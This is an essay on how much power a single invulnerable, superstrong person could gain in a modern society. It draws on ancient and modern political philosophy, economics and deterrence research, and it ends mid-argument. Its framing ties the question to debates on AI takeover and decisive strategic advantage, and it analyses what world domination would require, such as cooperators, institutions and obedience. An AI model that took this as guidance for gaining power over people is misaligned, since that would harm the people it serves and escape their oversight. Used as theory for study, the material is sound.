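# How much power a superpowered individual could gain in a modern society, and how the case compares with advanced AI

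## What the question asks, and the difference between ability and power

Political theorists have long asked how much control over a society one person could gain from an exceptional personal ability alone. An ancient Greek author imagined a man with a body as hard as adamant and considered whether he could put himself above the law. The familiar modern version is the comic-book hero whom no weapon can hurt. A newer, related dispute is about whether advanced AI would give its owner control of the world.

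Suppose that one adult cannot be injured and is far stronger than any human being has ever been, in a world otherwise like the present one. Nobody else has these powers. He is otherwise ordinary. He knows what an ordinary person knows, is no more persuasive than he was before, and can be in only one place at a time.

Intuitions about this man's power conflict, sometimes within a single page. In 2011 the blogger jordan179 sorted superheroes by how much they would change the real world, and expected the least from the big, strong, invulnerable ones because tanks and construction machines are strong too. Yet a few lines earlier, jordan179 had concluded that a ruthless "Powerhouse", a hero comparable to a field of nuclear missiles, "simply takes over". A commenter under the essay *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* is sceptical about mental gifts for a reason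 similar to jordan179's doubt about strength. Cameras and chess engines already reproduce some of the rarest human talents, the commenter argues, and secretly owning one would not make anyone "god emperor".

All these verdicts are based on what the gifted person can do. None of them covers how other people would respond, which makes up most of the problem.

### Power to and power over

*Capability* is what someone can do by himself, such as lift, survive, calculate or persuade. *Power over others* is the ability to determine what other people do or get, even when they object. Philosophers make much the same distinction between "power to" and "power over". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes their disagreement about how the two relate. The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as his present means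 to some future good, which is "power to". The sociologist Max Weber defined it as the probability that someone can carry out his will despite resistance, which is "power over". Some theorists treat "power over" as a kind of "power to", the capacity to impose one's will. Others, including Hanna Pitkin, think the two concepts are fundamentally different.

On either view, it takes an argument to get from "power to" to "power over". The philosopher Adam Bales explains why in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. A researcher who cures cancer may gain a great deal of power to, because the cure brings wealth, and the patients gain some as well, because they are healthier. Nobody loses anything in this case, whereas domination always has a victim. The fact that someone can now do much more therefore does not show that anyone else has lost control of their life. Bales adds that the link may still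 hold in practice, since people can use new abilities to acquire power over others, or can change the world in ways that their neighbours have to live with.

The invulnerable man does have power over people within his reach. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) describes three ways one person, Alice, can have power over another, Bob. She can make his life better or worse directly, for instance by breaking his arm. She can change his options, for instance by threatening to have his arm broken unless he hands over his firm's secrets. Or she can change what he believes and wants. The invulnerable man's body lets him break arms and threaten to break them, but it doesn't help him change what people believe and want.

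Lazar also measures power by its degree (how much is at stake for Bob), its scope (how much of Bob's life it covers) and its concentration (how many people Alice holds it over). The invulnerable man can kill anyone he can catch, so the degree of his power is about as high as possible. But he has to catch them, and the scope and concentration of his power are at first not much greater than a mugger's.

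Winning open fights is also only part of what social scientists count as power. The political theorist Steven Lukes (2012) begins with open conflict, in which one side prevails through rules, threats or rewards. He then adds control of the agenda, which can keep a grievance from being heard, and the shaping of what people want. Great strength doesn't help much with either of these. But Lukes also points out that power is a capacity that can work without being used, because people anticipate how the powerful will react and censor themselves. Legislators who had seen the man pull the doors of their chamber off the hinges might drop a bill he disliked, even if he never mentioned it.

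### Force, exchange and accepted authority

A mugger, a shopkeeper and a tax office can each get fifty dollars from the same person. The mugger uses force, meaning harm or the threat of it. The shopkeeper uses exchange, offering something the customer wants more than the money. The tax office relies largely on accepted authority, meaning that people pay because they believe they ought to, given who is demanding the money. In *On violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) held that the mark of authority is unquestioning recognition, which needs neither coercion nor persuasion.

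A person can have a great deal of one kind of power and little of another. Wentworth, in *Three Notions of “Power”*, gives the example of Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, who commanded a vast hierarchy yet sent foreign envoys home with presents often worth more than the ones they had brought. Kevin Systrom co-founded Instagram, which Facebook bought for $1 billion in 2012. The sale presumably made him very rich, but the company had 13 employees, so he had commanded hardly anybody. Wentworth's third example, the English dairy farmer Benjamin Jesty, had only capability. During the smallpox wave of 1774, he protected his wife and children by deliberately infecting them with cowpox, 20 years before Edward Jenner popularised the method. Louis XV of France, despite his wealth and authority, died of smallpox the same year.

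The emperor is the weakest of these examples. His generous presents may have been payment for the envoys' show of submission, and a man who could tax China had plenty to trade. Wentworth also groups force and authority together as "dominance", which he regards as mostly an evolved habit of backing down. A commenter objects that the core of dominance is the credible threat, and that threats and money can each be used to get the other, as when a robber uses a gun to get cash or a rich man buys a gun. This objection is a good reason to treat force and authority separately. The invulnerable man has unlimited force but, at first, no authority.

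A superpowered individual could quickly enter into exchange by selling his strength, though how much he would gain is less certain. In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes observed that a man's worth is his price and that the buyer sets it, so an able general commands a higher price in war than in peace. Authority is harder to gain because it has to come from other people. Hobbes thought a reputation for power could help, since it attracts people who need protection, and that this kind of power grows faster as it accumulates. Even so, he ranked extraordinary strength well below the power that many people create when they unite by consent behind one person or government.

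Hobbes did not always hold this view. *Hobbes and the Question of Power* (Field, 2014) shows that his earlier books equated a person's power with the faculties of body and mind, and treated riches and friends only as channels or signs of those faculties. By *Leviathan*, he thought that social relations create individual power, which may have no connection to natural gifts. His earlier view would suggest that the invulnerable man would be very powerful, but on his later view we would first need to know who supported him.

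### Why every ruler needs cooperators

The later view fits modern states better because they act through institutions. An *institution* is a lasting set of rules and roles, such as a court, an army, a market or a ministry, that works because many people keep following it. To collect taxes, for example, a state relies on employers to report wages, banks to pass on payments and clerks to check returns, and most people file without being physically forced to. Similarly, a court's judgment moves money only if a bank acts on it, and an army cannot move unless somebody fuels the trucks. Any ruler therefore depends on other people who carry out orders and could refuse, and this dependence is the *need for cooperators*.

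The invulnerable man could not do their work himself. If he visited a different person every ten minutes, sixteen hours a day, he would see about 35,000 people in a year, or roughly one in 1,700 in a country of 60 million. He would not know what any of them did after he left.

In the mid-sixteenth century, Étienne de La Boétie's *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* made the same point about ordinary tyrants. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he relies on his subjects to do his spying and beating. La Boétie wrote that five or six people directly influence the tyrant, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand hold posts under the six hundred. Below them, a hundred thousand or even millions are tied to the regime by favours, large or small. Two centuries later, David Hume's *Of the First Principles of Government* argued that force is always on the side of the governed, because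 they are many, so rulers have only opinion to support them. Even a Roman emperor who could coerce his subjects, Hume wrote, needed his own guards to follow him willingly.

Neither La Boétie nor Hume had an invulnerable man in mind, and part of their reasoning does not apply to one. La Boétie stresses that the tyrant is no Hercules or Samson, and he remarks that Roman emperors were more likely to be killed by their own archers than saved by them. An invulnerable ruler would not face that danger. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, rests the need for consent partly on people being nearly equal in bodily force, which is not true here. The argument about reach still applies. In the essay on first principles, Hume says nobody would fear a tyrant who ruled by fear alone, because a single man's bodily force "can reach but a small way". Enormous strength extends that reach somewhat, but one man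 still cannot watch enough people to do the work of a tax inspectorate.

Arendt reserves the word "power" for what a group has when it acts together, and calls what one person has "strength". She maintains that the many can always overpower even the strongest individual, but this may well be false of a man whom nothing can injure. Her examples are more convincing. When passengers on a New York subway train with broken doors refused the transit authorities' request to get off, the line shut down for four hours, affecting more than 50,000 people. In the Hungarian revolution, she notes, weapons passed from the government's side to the rebels within hours, once the people holding them stopped obeying. The invulnerable man could certainly clear one train, but he would have trouble with a city in which passengers, drivers and signal staff all refused to obey.

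A ruler does not need most people to like or even tolerate him. In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume writes that almost every government on record began in usurpation or conquest, and that a bold man at the head of an army or faction can often rule a population a hundred times larger than his following. Such a ruler keeps people from meeting and from learning one another's intentions. Even the men who carry out his orders may wish for his fall, but each is unsure whether the others would help overthrow him.

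So a ruler needs obedience from his cooperators, and fear and confusion can secure it for a long time. The invulnerable man therefore does not have to frighten 60 million people in person. He might frighten the six at the top of La Boétie's chain and leave the rest of it to run as before. Probably the most important question for this case is whether the six thousand would keep taking orders from ministers they knew were acting under duress. Arendt thought a ruler could stop depending on other people altogether only if he had an army of robot soldiers.

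### A scale of outcomes

"Taking over" can mean anything from getting away with a robbery to governing the planet, so it helps to specify the outcome.

| Outcome | What the person has | Whose cooperation it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Personal safety | Nobody can kill or punish him | Nobody's |
| Wealth | He can buy most of what is for sale | Buyers, banks, and courts that respect his property |
| Political influence | Officials or voters change their decisions because of him | People in office, or people who elect them |
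| Rule of a state | His orders settle what a country's institutions do, year after year | Officials, soldiers, police and taxpayers |
| World domination | No state or group anywhere can successfully resist him | The same people in every country that matters |

People don't always gain these in order. Systrom had wealth without ruling anything, and the Roman emperors killed by their own guards ruled an empire but weren't safe. The invulnerable man starts with more personal security than any dictator has had, but has yet to acquire the rest.

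The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines its title, a term used in writing on AI, as strategic superiority sufficient for an agent to achieve complete world domination, the bottom row of the table. Whether a lead is sufficient depends on circumstances, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the holder may have to be safe against every present and future attack. Enemies of the invulnerable man could not hurt his body, but they could attack his ministries and supply lines and undermine his officials' loyalty. He could destroy a great deal, and the threat of destruction might win him concessions, but his power to destroy an institution such as a central bank would not give him the ability to run it.

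Nobody has ever observed a superhuman person, so all the evidence about how much power one could gain is indirect. Philosophers' thought experiments can expose a bad inference but cannot measure anything. Estimates of what a superhuman could earn or extort, and formal models of one strong player against many weak ones, are only as good as their assumptions. Many individuals and small groups have seized states, but all of them were mortal. Statistics on gifted, strong and high-ranking people are real measurements, but living humans differ only within a narrow range, and patterns within that range may not continue beyond it. Experiments on human enhancement give some idea of how far anyone has yet gone beyond it. AI systems already outperform every human at some tasks, so the record of what they and their owners have gained is the closest thing to a direct test, though the ability it tests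 is much more like intellect than physical strength.

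## Philosophers on the man too strong to be punished

The ancient author who imagined a man as hard as adamant is unknown. Around AD 300 the philosopher Iamblichus copied long passages of an older treatise into his *Exhortation to Philosophy* without naming its author, and the German philologist Friedrich Blass identified the passages in 1889. Scholars have since proposed at least six authors, including Protagoras, Democritus and the Athenian oligarch Critias. Most now leave the question open and call him the Anonymus Iamblichi, or Iamblichus' unnamed author. Horky dates the treatise to the end of the fifth century BC in *Anonymus Iamblichi, On Excellence (Peri Aretēs)* and credits its author with the first substantial "Superman" thought experiment.

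### The man of adamant

The Anonymus wrote against people who admired anyone able to take more than his share, and who thought obeying the law was cowardice. In the sixth surviving fragment, he answers that people are too weak to live alone, so necessity drove them together. Living together without law would harm them even more than living alone. Law and justice therefore rule human beings, he argues, and nothing can displace them.

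This gives a reason to obey only to someone who shares the weakness. The author saw the difficulty and imagined a man born with a different nature. Wolfsdorf's translation in *The Anonymus Iamblichi* describes him as "unharmable in his flesh", immune to sickness and suffering, and "adamantine in both his body and his soul". Adamant was the hardest substance the Greeks could imagine. Nobody could punish this man for breaking the law, so one might expect his power to last however much he took.

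The Anonymus thought this man's power would not last. Even he could be secure only if he sided with the laws and used his strength to support them. Otherwise everyone else would become his enemy out of respect for law, and they would overcome him "either through skill or through force". The Anonymus concluded that even the strongest possible man keeps his power only through law and justice.

Many commentators have doubted this argument. *On the Political Outlook of the 'Anonymus Iamblichi'* (Sørensen 2021) calls it less than compelling and cites an objection, made by the classicist Ryan Balot among others, that the man was supposed to be invincible. But the ancient author stipulated that nothing could harm the man, not that nobody could stop him. A jailer could hold an unharmable man of ordinary strength as easily as any other prisoner. Greek myth had a precedent in the warrior Caeneus, whom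 Poseidon made invulnerable. The centaurs could not wound him, so they hammered him into the ground with tree trunks. "Skill" could include many such methods. However, the author never explains how the crowd would overcome the man or how strong he is, and the conclusion depends on both.

The reply also assumes that people would want to fight the man. The author may have been flattering his readers as much as making a prediction. Sørensen argues that the author was a rich Athenian who disliked politics and accepted democracy, but thought it failed to protect the property of people like himself. On this reading, he reminded the Athenians that they liked to think the whole people guarded the laws, so that he could criticise them for not living up to it. Athenian speakers used the same idea in court. Demosthenes told a jury that the laws are "just inscribed letters" and cannot come running when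 someone cries for help, so their strength comes from the citizens who act on them. This is a fair account of how law works, but it doesn't show that citizens would act against a man who could kill anyone who came near him.

The seventh fragment, which Sørensen reads as part of the same argument, explains where tyrants come from. Most of it compares life with and without respect for law. Where people respect the law they trust one another, so money circulates and even a little of it is enough. Where they don't, they hoard money, plot against anyone who is doing well, and sleep badly. The author counts tyranny among the results of lawlessness. He argues that a tyrant can rise only after the people have abandoned law and justice, when "government over them and protection of them goes over to one man". A man would have to be made of adamant rather than flesh to strip a whole people of its laws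 by himself, so the author says it is stupid to think, as many people do, that a tyrant takes away a city's freedom by force.

Translators disagree about the end of this passage. In Wolfsdorf's version, the tyrant gains his position because law and justice have gone. In Horky's, he can gain it only by restoring them.

The two fragments are also in some tension. In the sixth, a man of adamant would lose to the multitude, while in the seventh, a man would need to be of adamant to beat it. Narecki (2025), in *On the Destructive Role of mneme in Anonymus Iamblichi*, takes the seventh to mean that even a man as hard as steel could not do it alone, but the wording leaves open whether being of adamant would be enough.

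Neither fragment deals with the case that should have worried the author most, an adamant man in a city that has given up on its laws. In the sixth fragment the multitude beats him because it respects the law, but in the seventh the author admits that multitudes sometimes stop respecting it. In such a city the man would not face a united people, and he would have a far better body than the tyrants who manage to rule such places. On the author's premises, his prospects depend at least as much on whether the city respects its laws as on his body.

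Elsewhere in the treatise, the Anonymus says that people don't enjoy honouring someone else because they feel they are losing something themselves, and that they come round only slowly. They particularly dislike anyone who suddenly becomes rich, wise, good or brave. A man who suddenly gained superhuman strength would therefore be strongly resented. But he might have less reason than most people to be greedy. The Anonymus thinks people want money largely because they fear illness, old age, fires and deaths in the family, and an unharmable man could stop worrying about several of these. He would still have the other motives the Anonymus lists, which are rivalry, jealousy and political ambition.

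### Callicles and the ring of Gyges

Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias*, is the most famous spokesman for the opposite view. He claims that the weak majority make the laws because they fear stronger men, and that they call it unjust to take more than an equal share only to protect themselves. They catch the strongest while young, like lion cubs, and tame them with talk of equality. But when a man of sufficient force appears, Callicles says, he "bursts his bonds, and breaks free" (W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation), tramples on the laws, and turns out to be the master rather than the slave.

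Callicles' evidence is a poem by Pindar in which Heracles drives off Geryon's cattle without paying for them. Callicles has to turn to a demigod to find someone strong enough to ignore the law. Heracles' strength gets him only cattle, and nothing in the lines that Callicles half remembers shows it giving him command over anyone.

Plato's Socrates replies by asking whether the many are by nature superior to the one. Callicles, who has just agreed that "superior", "stronger" and "better" mean the same thing, says "Of course." Socrates then argues that the rules of the many are the rules of the superior, and so are naturally fair by Callicles' own standard. Callicles also admits that most people believe in equal shares and think it more shameful to do wrong than to suffer it. He then protests that by "the stronger" he meant wiser and better men, not a mob with physical strength.

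This works well as a refutation of Callicles, but it relies on his "Of course". Someone defending an invulnerable man would not have to agree. Socrates, like the Anonymus, argues from numbers, and the argument succeeds only if enough ordinary people are together stronger than the extraordinary one.

The ring of Gyges gives its wearer a different power, invisibility. In *The Republic*, Plato's brother Glaucon sets out a theory that justice is a bargain among people who would like to do wrong but are more afraid of suffering it. In the translation that Horky quotes, a man who could do wrong safely would be "crazy" to agree to such a bargain. Glaucon then tells of a man who finds that he becomes invisible when he turns his ring inwards. The man arranges to join the messengers going to the royal court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon uses the story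 to ask whether anyone would stay honest if he were certain of getting away with doing wrong.

Glaucon is asking about motives, and he assumes the plan would succeed. The ring gets its owner past the guards, but he also needs a place among the messengers, an accomplice inside the palace, and an existing kingdom to take over, where people already obey the throne. Glaucon never explains why the king's officers obeyed the man who replaced him.

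The ring also protects its owner in a way that adamant skin would not, because people can't unite against a criminal they can't identify. An invulnerable man who robbed a treasury would be the only possible suspect, so everyone would know whom to oppose.

Glaucon doubts that any man has "such an iron nature" that he would stay just with the ring on his finger. The Greek word translated as "iron" means "adamantine". *L'homme d'acier, ἀδαμάντινος ἀνήρ. De l'Anonyme de Jamblique à Platon* (Lacore 1997) argues that Plato reused and altered the Anonymus's image. The Anonymus thought a man would need to be made of adamant to overthrow the law, while in Glaucon's speech he would need to be made of it to go on obeying the law.

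### Exile or obedience

Aristotle, in the third book of his *Politics*, asks what a city should do with someone so outstanding in virtue and political ability that everyone else together could not compare with him. He says such a person is like a "God among men" and is no longer really part of the city. Laws are for equals, so it would be ridiculous to make them for him. Aristotle refers to a fable in which the hares demand equality for all in an assembly of the beasts. In other tellings, the lions reply by asking where the hares' claws and teeth are.

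One response is to send the man away. Democracies such as Athens practised ostracism, a vote to banish a citizen for ten years, and Aristotle says they used it on men who had become too powerful through wealth, friends or other political influence. He cites the myth in which the Argonauts left Heracles behind because their talking ship, the Argo, feared he would be too much for the rest of the crew. He also says that when another tyrant sent a messenger to ask Periander for advice, Periander silently cut down the tallest ears of corn until the field was level. Aristotle adds that strong states treat other cities the same way, as Athens did when it humbled Samos, Chios and Lesbos.

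Aristotle sees some justice in this policy when a man stands out in strength, wealth or popularity, although he complains that cities mostly used it for factional ends. But he thinks it would be wrong to banish a man who stands out in virtue, and that ruling him would be like claiming to rule Zeus, so the only course left is for everyone to obey him gladly. The invulnerable man's superiority is bodily, so he has not earned that obedience and belongs with the candidates for exile.

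It is hard to see how a city could exile him, though. An ostracised Athenian left because the city could have seized or killed him if he had stayed, but the man of adamant could ignore the vote. Leaving him behind, as the Argonauts did with Heracles, would work better, but that is easier for a ship's crew than for a city. The Athenians did evacuate Athens when the Persians invaded in 480 BC, but they had a fleet, allies and the hope of coming back.

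Two of Aristotle's later remarks about kings also apply here. He would give a lawful king a guard stronger than any individual or small group, but weaker than the people as a whole. A city can limit the size of a guard, but not the strength of an invulnerable man. Aristotle also says that kings rely on their friends as extra eyes, ears, hands and feet, and that these friends won't do the work unless they want what the king wants.

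### Equality as the reason for law

The Greeks treated the overwhelmingly strong man as a marginal puzzle in political theory, but Hobbes began from the claim that no such man exists. In Part I of *Leviathan*, he accepts that some people are plainly stronger or quicker than others, but says that the difference doesn't amount to much because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Hobbes thinks that people are even more equal in mind, since experience teaches everyone much the same prudence. As proof, he says that everybody is satisfied with his own share of it.

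This equality consists of being able to kill one another, and much of Hobbes's theory follows from it. People who are roughly equal have equal hopes of getting what they want, so they become rivals and then fear one another. Each is safest if he strikes first and keeps mastering others until nobody left can threaten him. Nobody can reach that point, because anyone can still be killed, so people have a reason to accept a common power that keeps them all in check.

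The Roman poet Lucan, whom Horky includes among later writers on supermen, compared Julius Caesar to a lightning bolt that nothing could stop. The senators who stabbed Caesar in 44 BC used both of Hobbes's methods for killing a stronger man, plotting in secret and joining with others.

True invulnerability defeats both methods. Hobbes considered a similar case in *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, a later chapter of *Leviathan*. He says that all people originally had a right to rule everyone else, and gave it up only because they could not enforce it. He adds that a "man of power irresistible" would have had no reason not to rule as he saw fit, defending himself and everyone else. Hobbes uses this to explain God's right to rule, which he bases on God's overwhelming power rather than on our gratitude for being created.

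Hobbes's argument supports the superman's rule less than it seems to, because an irresistible man is much more powerful than an unharmable one. God can reach everybody at once, while the man of adamant can reach only the people near him. Hobbes says in the same chapter that a king properly reigns only over those he governs by his word, with promises of reward and threats of punishment. Stones and animals are not God's subjects in this sense, and neither are atheists, who take no notice of his commands and whom Hobbes counts as enemies. If even God doesn't strictly reign over people who ignore him, a man who can only break things would have serious trouble ruling anyone who ignores his orders.

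Hume thought that even a despot needs the willing support of his guards, but he also considered subjects with no power to resist. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined that we lived among creatures who could reason, but were so weak in body and mind that they were "incapable of all resistance" and could never make us feel their anger. Hume thought that we would be obliged, out of humanity, to treat them gently, but that we would owe them nothing as a matter of justice and they could have no property rights against us. He reasoned that a society requires some degree of equality, whereas in this case we would only command and they would only obey.

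Hume was thinking of human beings as the stronger side, but if a superman arrived, everyone else might be in the creatures' position. Hume's condition is very demanding, though, because the weaker party must have no way to make its resentment felt. In his own discussion of women, he says that men, when united, have enough bodily force in every country to keep women in complete subjection, yet women commonly break up the men's alliance and share in the rights of society. He attributes this to their charm and powers of persuasion. That explanation is dated, but he is right that the physically weaker side can have other kinds of leverage. Ordinary people would be like Hume's creatures only if the superman wanted nothing that they could refuse him.

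The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the same facts to help explain why legal systems exist. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he listed some plain truths about human beings without which our laws would look quite different. People are vulnerable to attack, and they are approximately equal, in that nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest for long without help, since even the strongest man has to sleep. Hart inferred that a system of mutual restraint is in everyone's interest, including that of the strong, and that this makes it possible to punish the few who break the rules.

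Hart distinguished vulnerability from equality. If everybody grew a shell that no weapon could pierce, rules against killing would lose their point, but people would still be equals and would still need rules about property and promises. If only one man grew the shell, everyone else would need the law as much as before, but he would lose one of his main reasons for accepting it. Hart saw something similar among states, some of which are so much stronger than others that organised punishment cannot work as it does inside a country. International law still exists, which suggests that a much stronger party can have reasons to follow rules that nobody can force on it.

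### What invulnerability changes

The arguments of the Anonymus, Socrates, Hobbes and Hart all require that the people around the strong man can kill or contain him, and that enough of them are willing to act together.

An invulnerable man can't be killed or punished by injury, and he needn't fear assassination as Roman emperors did. Invulnerability doesn't by itself prevent containment, though. Whether people could hold him depends on how his strength compares with the best walls, chains and pits available, and the answer might be different while he slept. If he were no stronger than a wrestler, they could keep him in a cell for life, but if he could tear through any wall, the first claim would fail almost completely.

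The man's invulnerability also makes people less willing to unite against him. Someone who joins a rising against a mortal tyrant risks his life for a real chance of ending the tyranny. Against an invulnerable tyrant the risk is at least as high and the chance is much lower, so more people will wait for somebody else to go first, a problem game theorists have modelled. Hobbes says in *Leviathan* that no fixed number of allies makes people safe, because the number they need depends on the enemy they fear. He adds that even a large crowd offers no protection if its members all follow their own judgement. No number of people could kill the man of adamant, and even containing him would take planning and discipline that frightened crowds rarely have. The Anonymus's confidence that the multitude would win is therefore hard to defend as it stands.

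His claim that the man would not keep his position is easier to defend, because people can deny the man a position without touching him. The most important way is to refuse his orders. Demosthenes said that laws do nothing until somebody carries them out, and the same is true of a superman's orders. The man can punish those who refuse, one by one and horribly, and the Anonymus was not optimistic about how people would respond. He wrote that most people cannot control their love of life or their love of money. Refusal would probably be patchy, and strongest among people who were out of the man's reach or whose disobedience he couldn't detect, such as a clerk who deliberately loses a file.

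Exile and isolation are weaker versions of the same thing. If people can't drive him out, they can leave when he arrives, refuse to eat with him or work for him, and warn the next town. How much this hurts him depends on his mind. The Greek man of adamant is immune to suffering and, in Wolfsdorf's translation, has a soul as hard as his body, so loneliness presumably wouldn't trouble him. Horky translates the same phrase as "body and life", which allows for a man who can't be wounded but can still be miserable. The modern version has an ordinary mind and would miss company as much as anyone. A man who needed nothing from other people would be immune to all these pressures, but he would also have little to gain from ruling them.

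If he does want something, his methods affect how much he can take. The Anonymus noticed that frightened people bury their money and stop dealing with one another, so a rich city runs short of cash. An invulnerable robber could keep taking whatever he found, but he would find less each year. The Anonymus's advice to use such strength to support the law was more practical than his critics allow, because it would give the man a place in a city that still worked, with neighbours who had a reason to want him there.

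## An invulnerable man today: money, threats and office

The Anonymus Iamblichi advised an invulnerable man to use his strength to support the laws. The modern equivalent would be to take a job, and turning a generator is the easiest job to put a price on.

### What his strength would earn

Suppose the man turns the shaft of a one-gigawatt generator, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, day and night for a year. He would produce 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would sell for about $438 million at a wholesale price of $50 each. If he stopped for eight hours every night, he would make $292 million, slightly more than the $275 million that Forbes estimated the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo earned in the year to May 2025.

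This is a poor return on such an unusual body. A fit person can keep up about 100 watts through a working day, so the man would be doing the work of ten million people. But eight hours of one person's cranking yields less than a kilowatt-hour, which is worth about four cents. On a crank one metre long, turning once a second, he would have to push with a force equal to the weight of about 16,000 tonnes, and the handle would have to withstand it.

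Heavy lifting has the same problem, because machines already do it. In 2008 a crane at the Yantai shipyard in China lifted a barge weighing 20,133 tonnes. However strong the man was, he could not match that on an ordinary concrete floor, because the floor would start to fail under him at roughly 160 tonnes. Typical concrete crushes at a pressure of about 40 megapascals, and the soles of two shoes cover around 400 square centimetres.

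Cargo in orbit is worth far more per kilogram, but he couldn't put it there by strength alone. Orbital speed is about eight kilometres a second. Throwing a satellite that fast within the reach of his arm would subject it to more than a million times the force of gravity. That would crush it, and the air would burn up what was left. This estimate therefore assumes he can also fly, like Superman.

In 2024 SpaceX, the largest launch company, listed a Falcon 9 launch at about $70 million. The rocket can carry about 17 tonnes and still bring its booster back, so the price is a little over $4,000 a kilogram. Rockets worldwide put roughly 2,000 tonnes into orbit that year, and the figure has grown since. If the man had carried all of it at SpaceX's price, he would have earned about $8 billion. The real market is smaller, because most of that mass was SpaceX's own satellites, and SpaceX wouldn't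 pay him more than it costs to launch them itself.

He might do better by charging less. If he made ten trips a day with 100 tonnes each, he would carry 365,000 tonnes a year and gross $36.5 billion at $100 a kilogram. But he would need customers for about 180 times as much cargo as the whole world launched into orbit in 2024.

The highest estimate comes from Alexander Wales's short story *A Common Sense Guide to Doing the Most Good*, in which Superman auctions his time in five-minute blocks and gives the money to charity. He has 278 blocks a day to sell, few sell for less than a million dollars, and he makes over $100 billion in his first full year. That figure depends on him never sleeping, losing almost no time in travel, and finding about a hundred thousand errands a year worth a million dollars each.

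| Work | Extra assumptions | Gross income in a year | Time the US federal government takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a generator 16 hours a day | None | $292 million | 22 minutes |
| Turning a generator day and night | No sleep | $438 million | 33 minutes |
| Carrying all the cargo launched in 2024 | Flight | $8 billion | 10 hours |
| Carrying 365,000 tonnes to orbit cheaply | Flight and enormous new demand | $36.5 billion | Just under 2 days |
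| Auctioning five-minute blocks, as in Wales's story | Flight, great speed, no sleep | $101 billion | About 5 days |

The last column uses federal spending of about $7 trillion a year, roughly the 2025 figure. Private fortunes are a closer comparison, but the man would still have to crank the generator for more than 900 years to earn $400 billion, a level Elon Musk's wealth passed in December 2024.

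He may earn more from his immunity to harm than from his strength, because machines are much worse at replacing the immunity. The wrecked reactors at Fukushima in Japan contain an estimated 880 tonnes of melted fuel, so radioactive that nobody can go near it. In November 2024, more than thirteen years after the accident, a remote-controlled device brought out the first sample, which weighed less than a gram. The Japanese government has put the cost of dismantling the plant at about 8 trillion yen, or more than $50 billion. A man who could walk in and carry the fuel out could ask for a good part of that. Few jobs are like this one, though, and he would need other people to build the containers, store the waste and decontaminate him.

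He could also steal gold. The US Treasury keeps about 4,600 tonnes at Fort Knox in Kentucky, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and at 150 tonnes a load he could take it all in about thirty trips. But he would have trouble selling it, because every legitimate dealer would know where it came from, and he could accept payment by bank transfer only if a bank were willing to hold his account. He couldn't carry off most modern money, because it consists of entries in bank records.

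H. G. Wells's 1904 story "The Country of the Blind" is about a man whose gift has very little value to the people around him. A mountaineer named Nunez falls into a sealed valley in the Andes, where everyone has been blind for fourteen generations. He remembers the proverb that in the country of the blind the one-eyed man is king, and he expects to rule. But the people have arranged their lives around hearing and touch. They work at night, their houses have no windows, and they take his talk of seeing for madness. He threatens them with a spade, runs away, gets hungry, and comes back to submit. Later their doctor proposes to cure him by cutting out his eyes.

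Wells wrote his story so that Nunez never gets a chance to show what sight is good for, whereas the invulnerable man could prove his strength in seconds. But modern societies have adapted to weak bodies much as the valley's people had adapted to blindness. They have forklifts, cranes and power stations, so an immensely strong man would impress them, but they wouldn't need him very much.

### Why an economist's Superman doesn't rule

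The economist J. Brian O'Roark is the author of *Why Superman Doesn't Take Over the World*. In a 2019 post about the book, *What Superheroes can tell us about Economics*, he describes economic forces that are "beyond even the most over-powered hero's control". He uses Superman to illustrate how institutions help an economy grow, and the Avengers to illustrate comparative advantage. In an NPR item with the same title as the book, Vanek Smith and Hirsch summarize his view that economic law governs everyone, including superheroes.

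Comparative advantage is the principle that people gain by specialising in the work for which they give up the least other work, even if one of them is better than the rest at everything. The invulnerable man's generator brings in $50,000 an hour. If he spent an hour checking tax returns instead, he would give up enough to pay a thousand clerks $50 each to do it, and he is no better at it than they are. He should therefore sell his strength and leave administration to other people.

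The point about institutions resembles the Anonymus's warning that frightened people bury their money. If the man wrecked the courts and banks to get a bigger share of the wealth, he would get it, but there would be much less wealth in total.

All this gives a Superman who wants to be rich a good reason not to seize power. The reason is much weaker for one who enjoys being obeyed. There is also an economic argument for seizing power. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson compared bandits who raid a place and move on with a bandit who settles there and keeps the others out. The settled bandit will collect again next year, so he gains by taking only part of what people produce and by keeping order so that they produce more. By this reasoning, the invulnerable man might make the most money by ruling. However, Olson's bandit relies on a gang to collect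 the taxes.

### Destroying, deterring and governing

If the man prefers threats to wages, a lot depends on what he is asking for.

He is best at destruction. In 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on an analysis by the US energy regulator, which found that a coordinated attack on only nine of the country's 55,000 transmission substations could black out most of it on a hot summer day. The man could not carry out that attack because he couldn't be at nine substations at once. But a large transformer can take a year or more to replace, so he could wreck sites faster than engineers could repair them. Guards could stop him only by finding some way to hold him.

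He would probably also be good at deterrence, which means using a threat to stop people from doing something. "Leave me alone" is an easy demand to meet, because people can comply by doing nothing. He would also know at once if the police ignored it and came to arrest him. Most governments would soon decide that prosecuting him for burglary wasn't worth it.

Getting people to act is harder. The economist Thomas Schelling called this compellence in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and noted that it needs a deadline, a clear statement of how much compliance is enough, and some assurance that the harm will stop once the victim complies. jordan179 likened the superhero to a field of missiles, so nuclear weapons are a useful comparison. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied about 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 that were meant to make another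 state do something, and found that states with nuclear weapons got their way no more often than those without.

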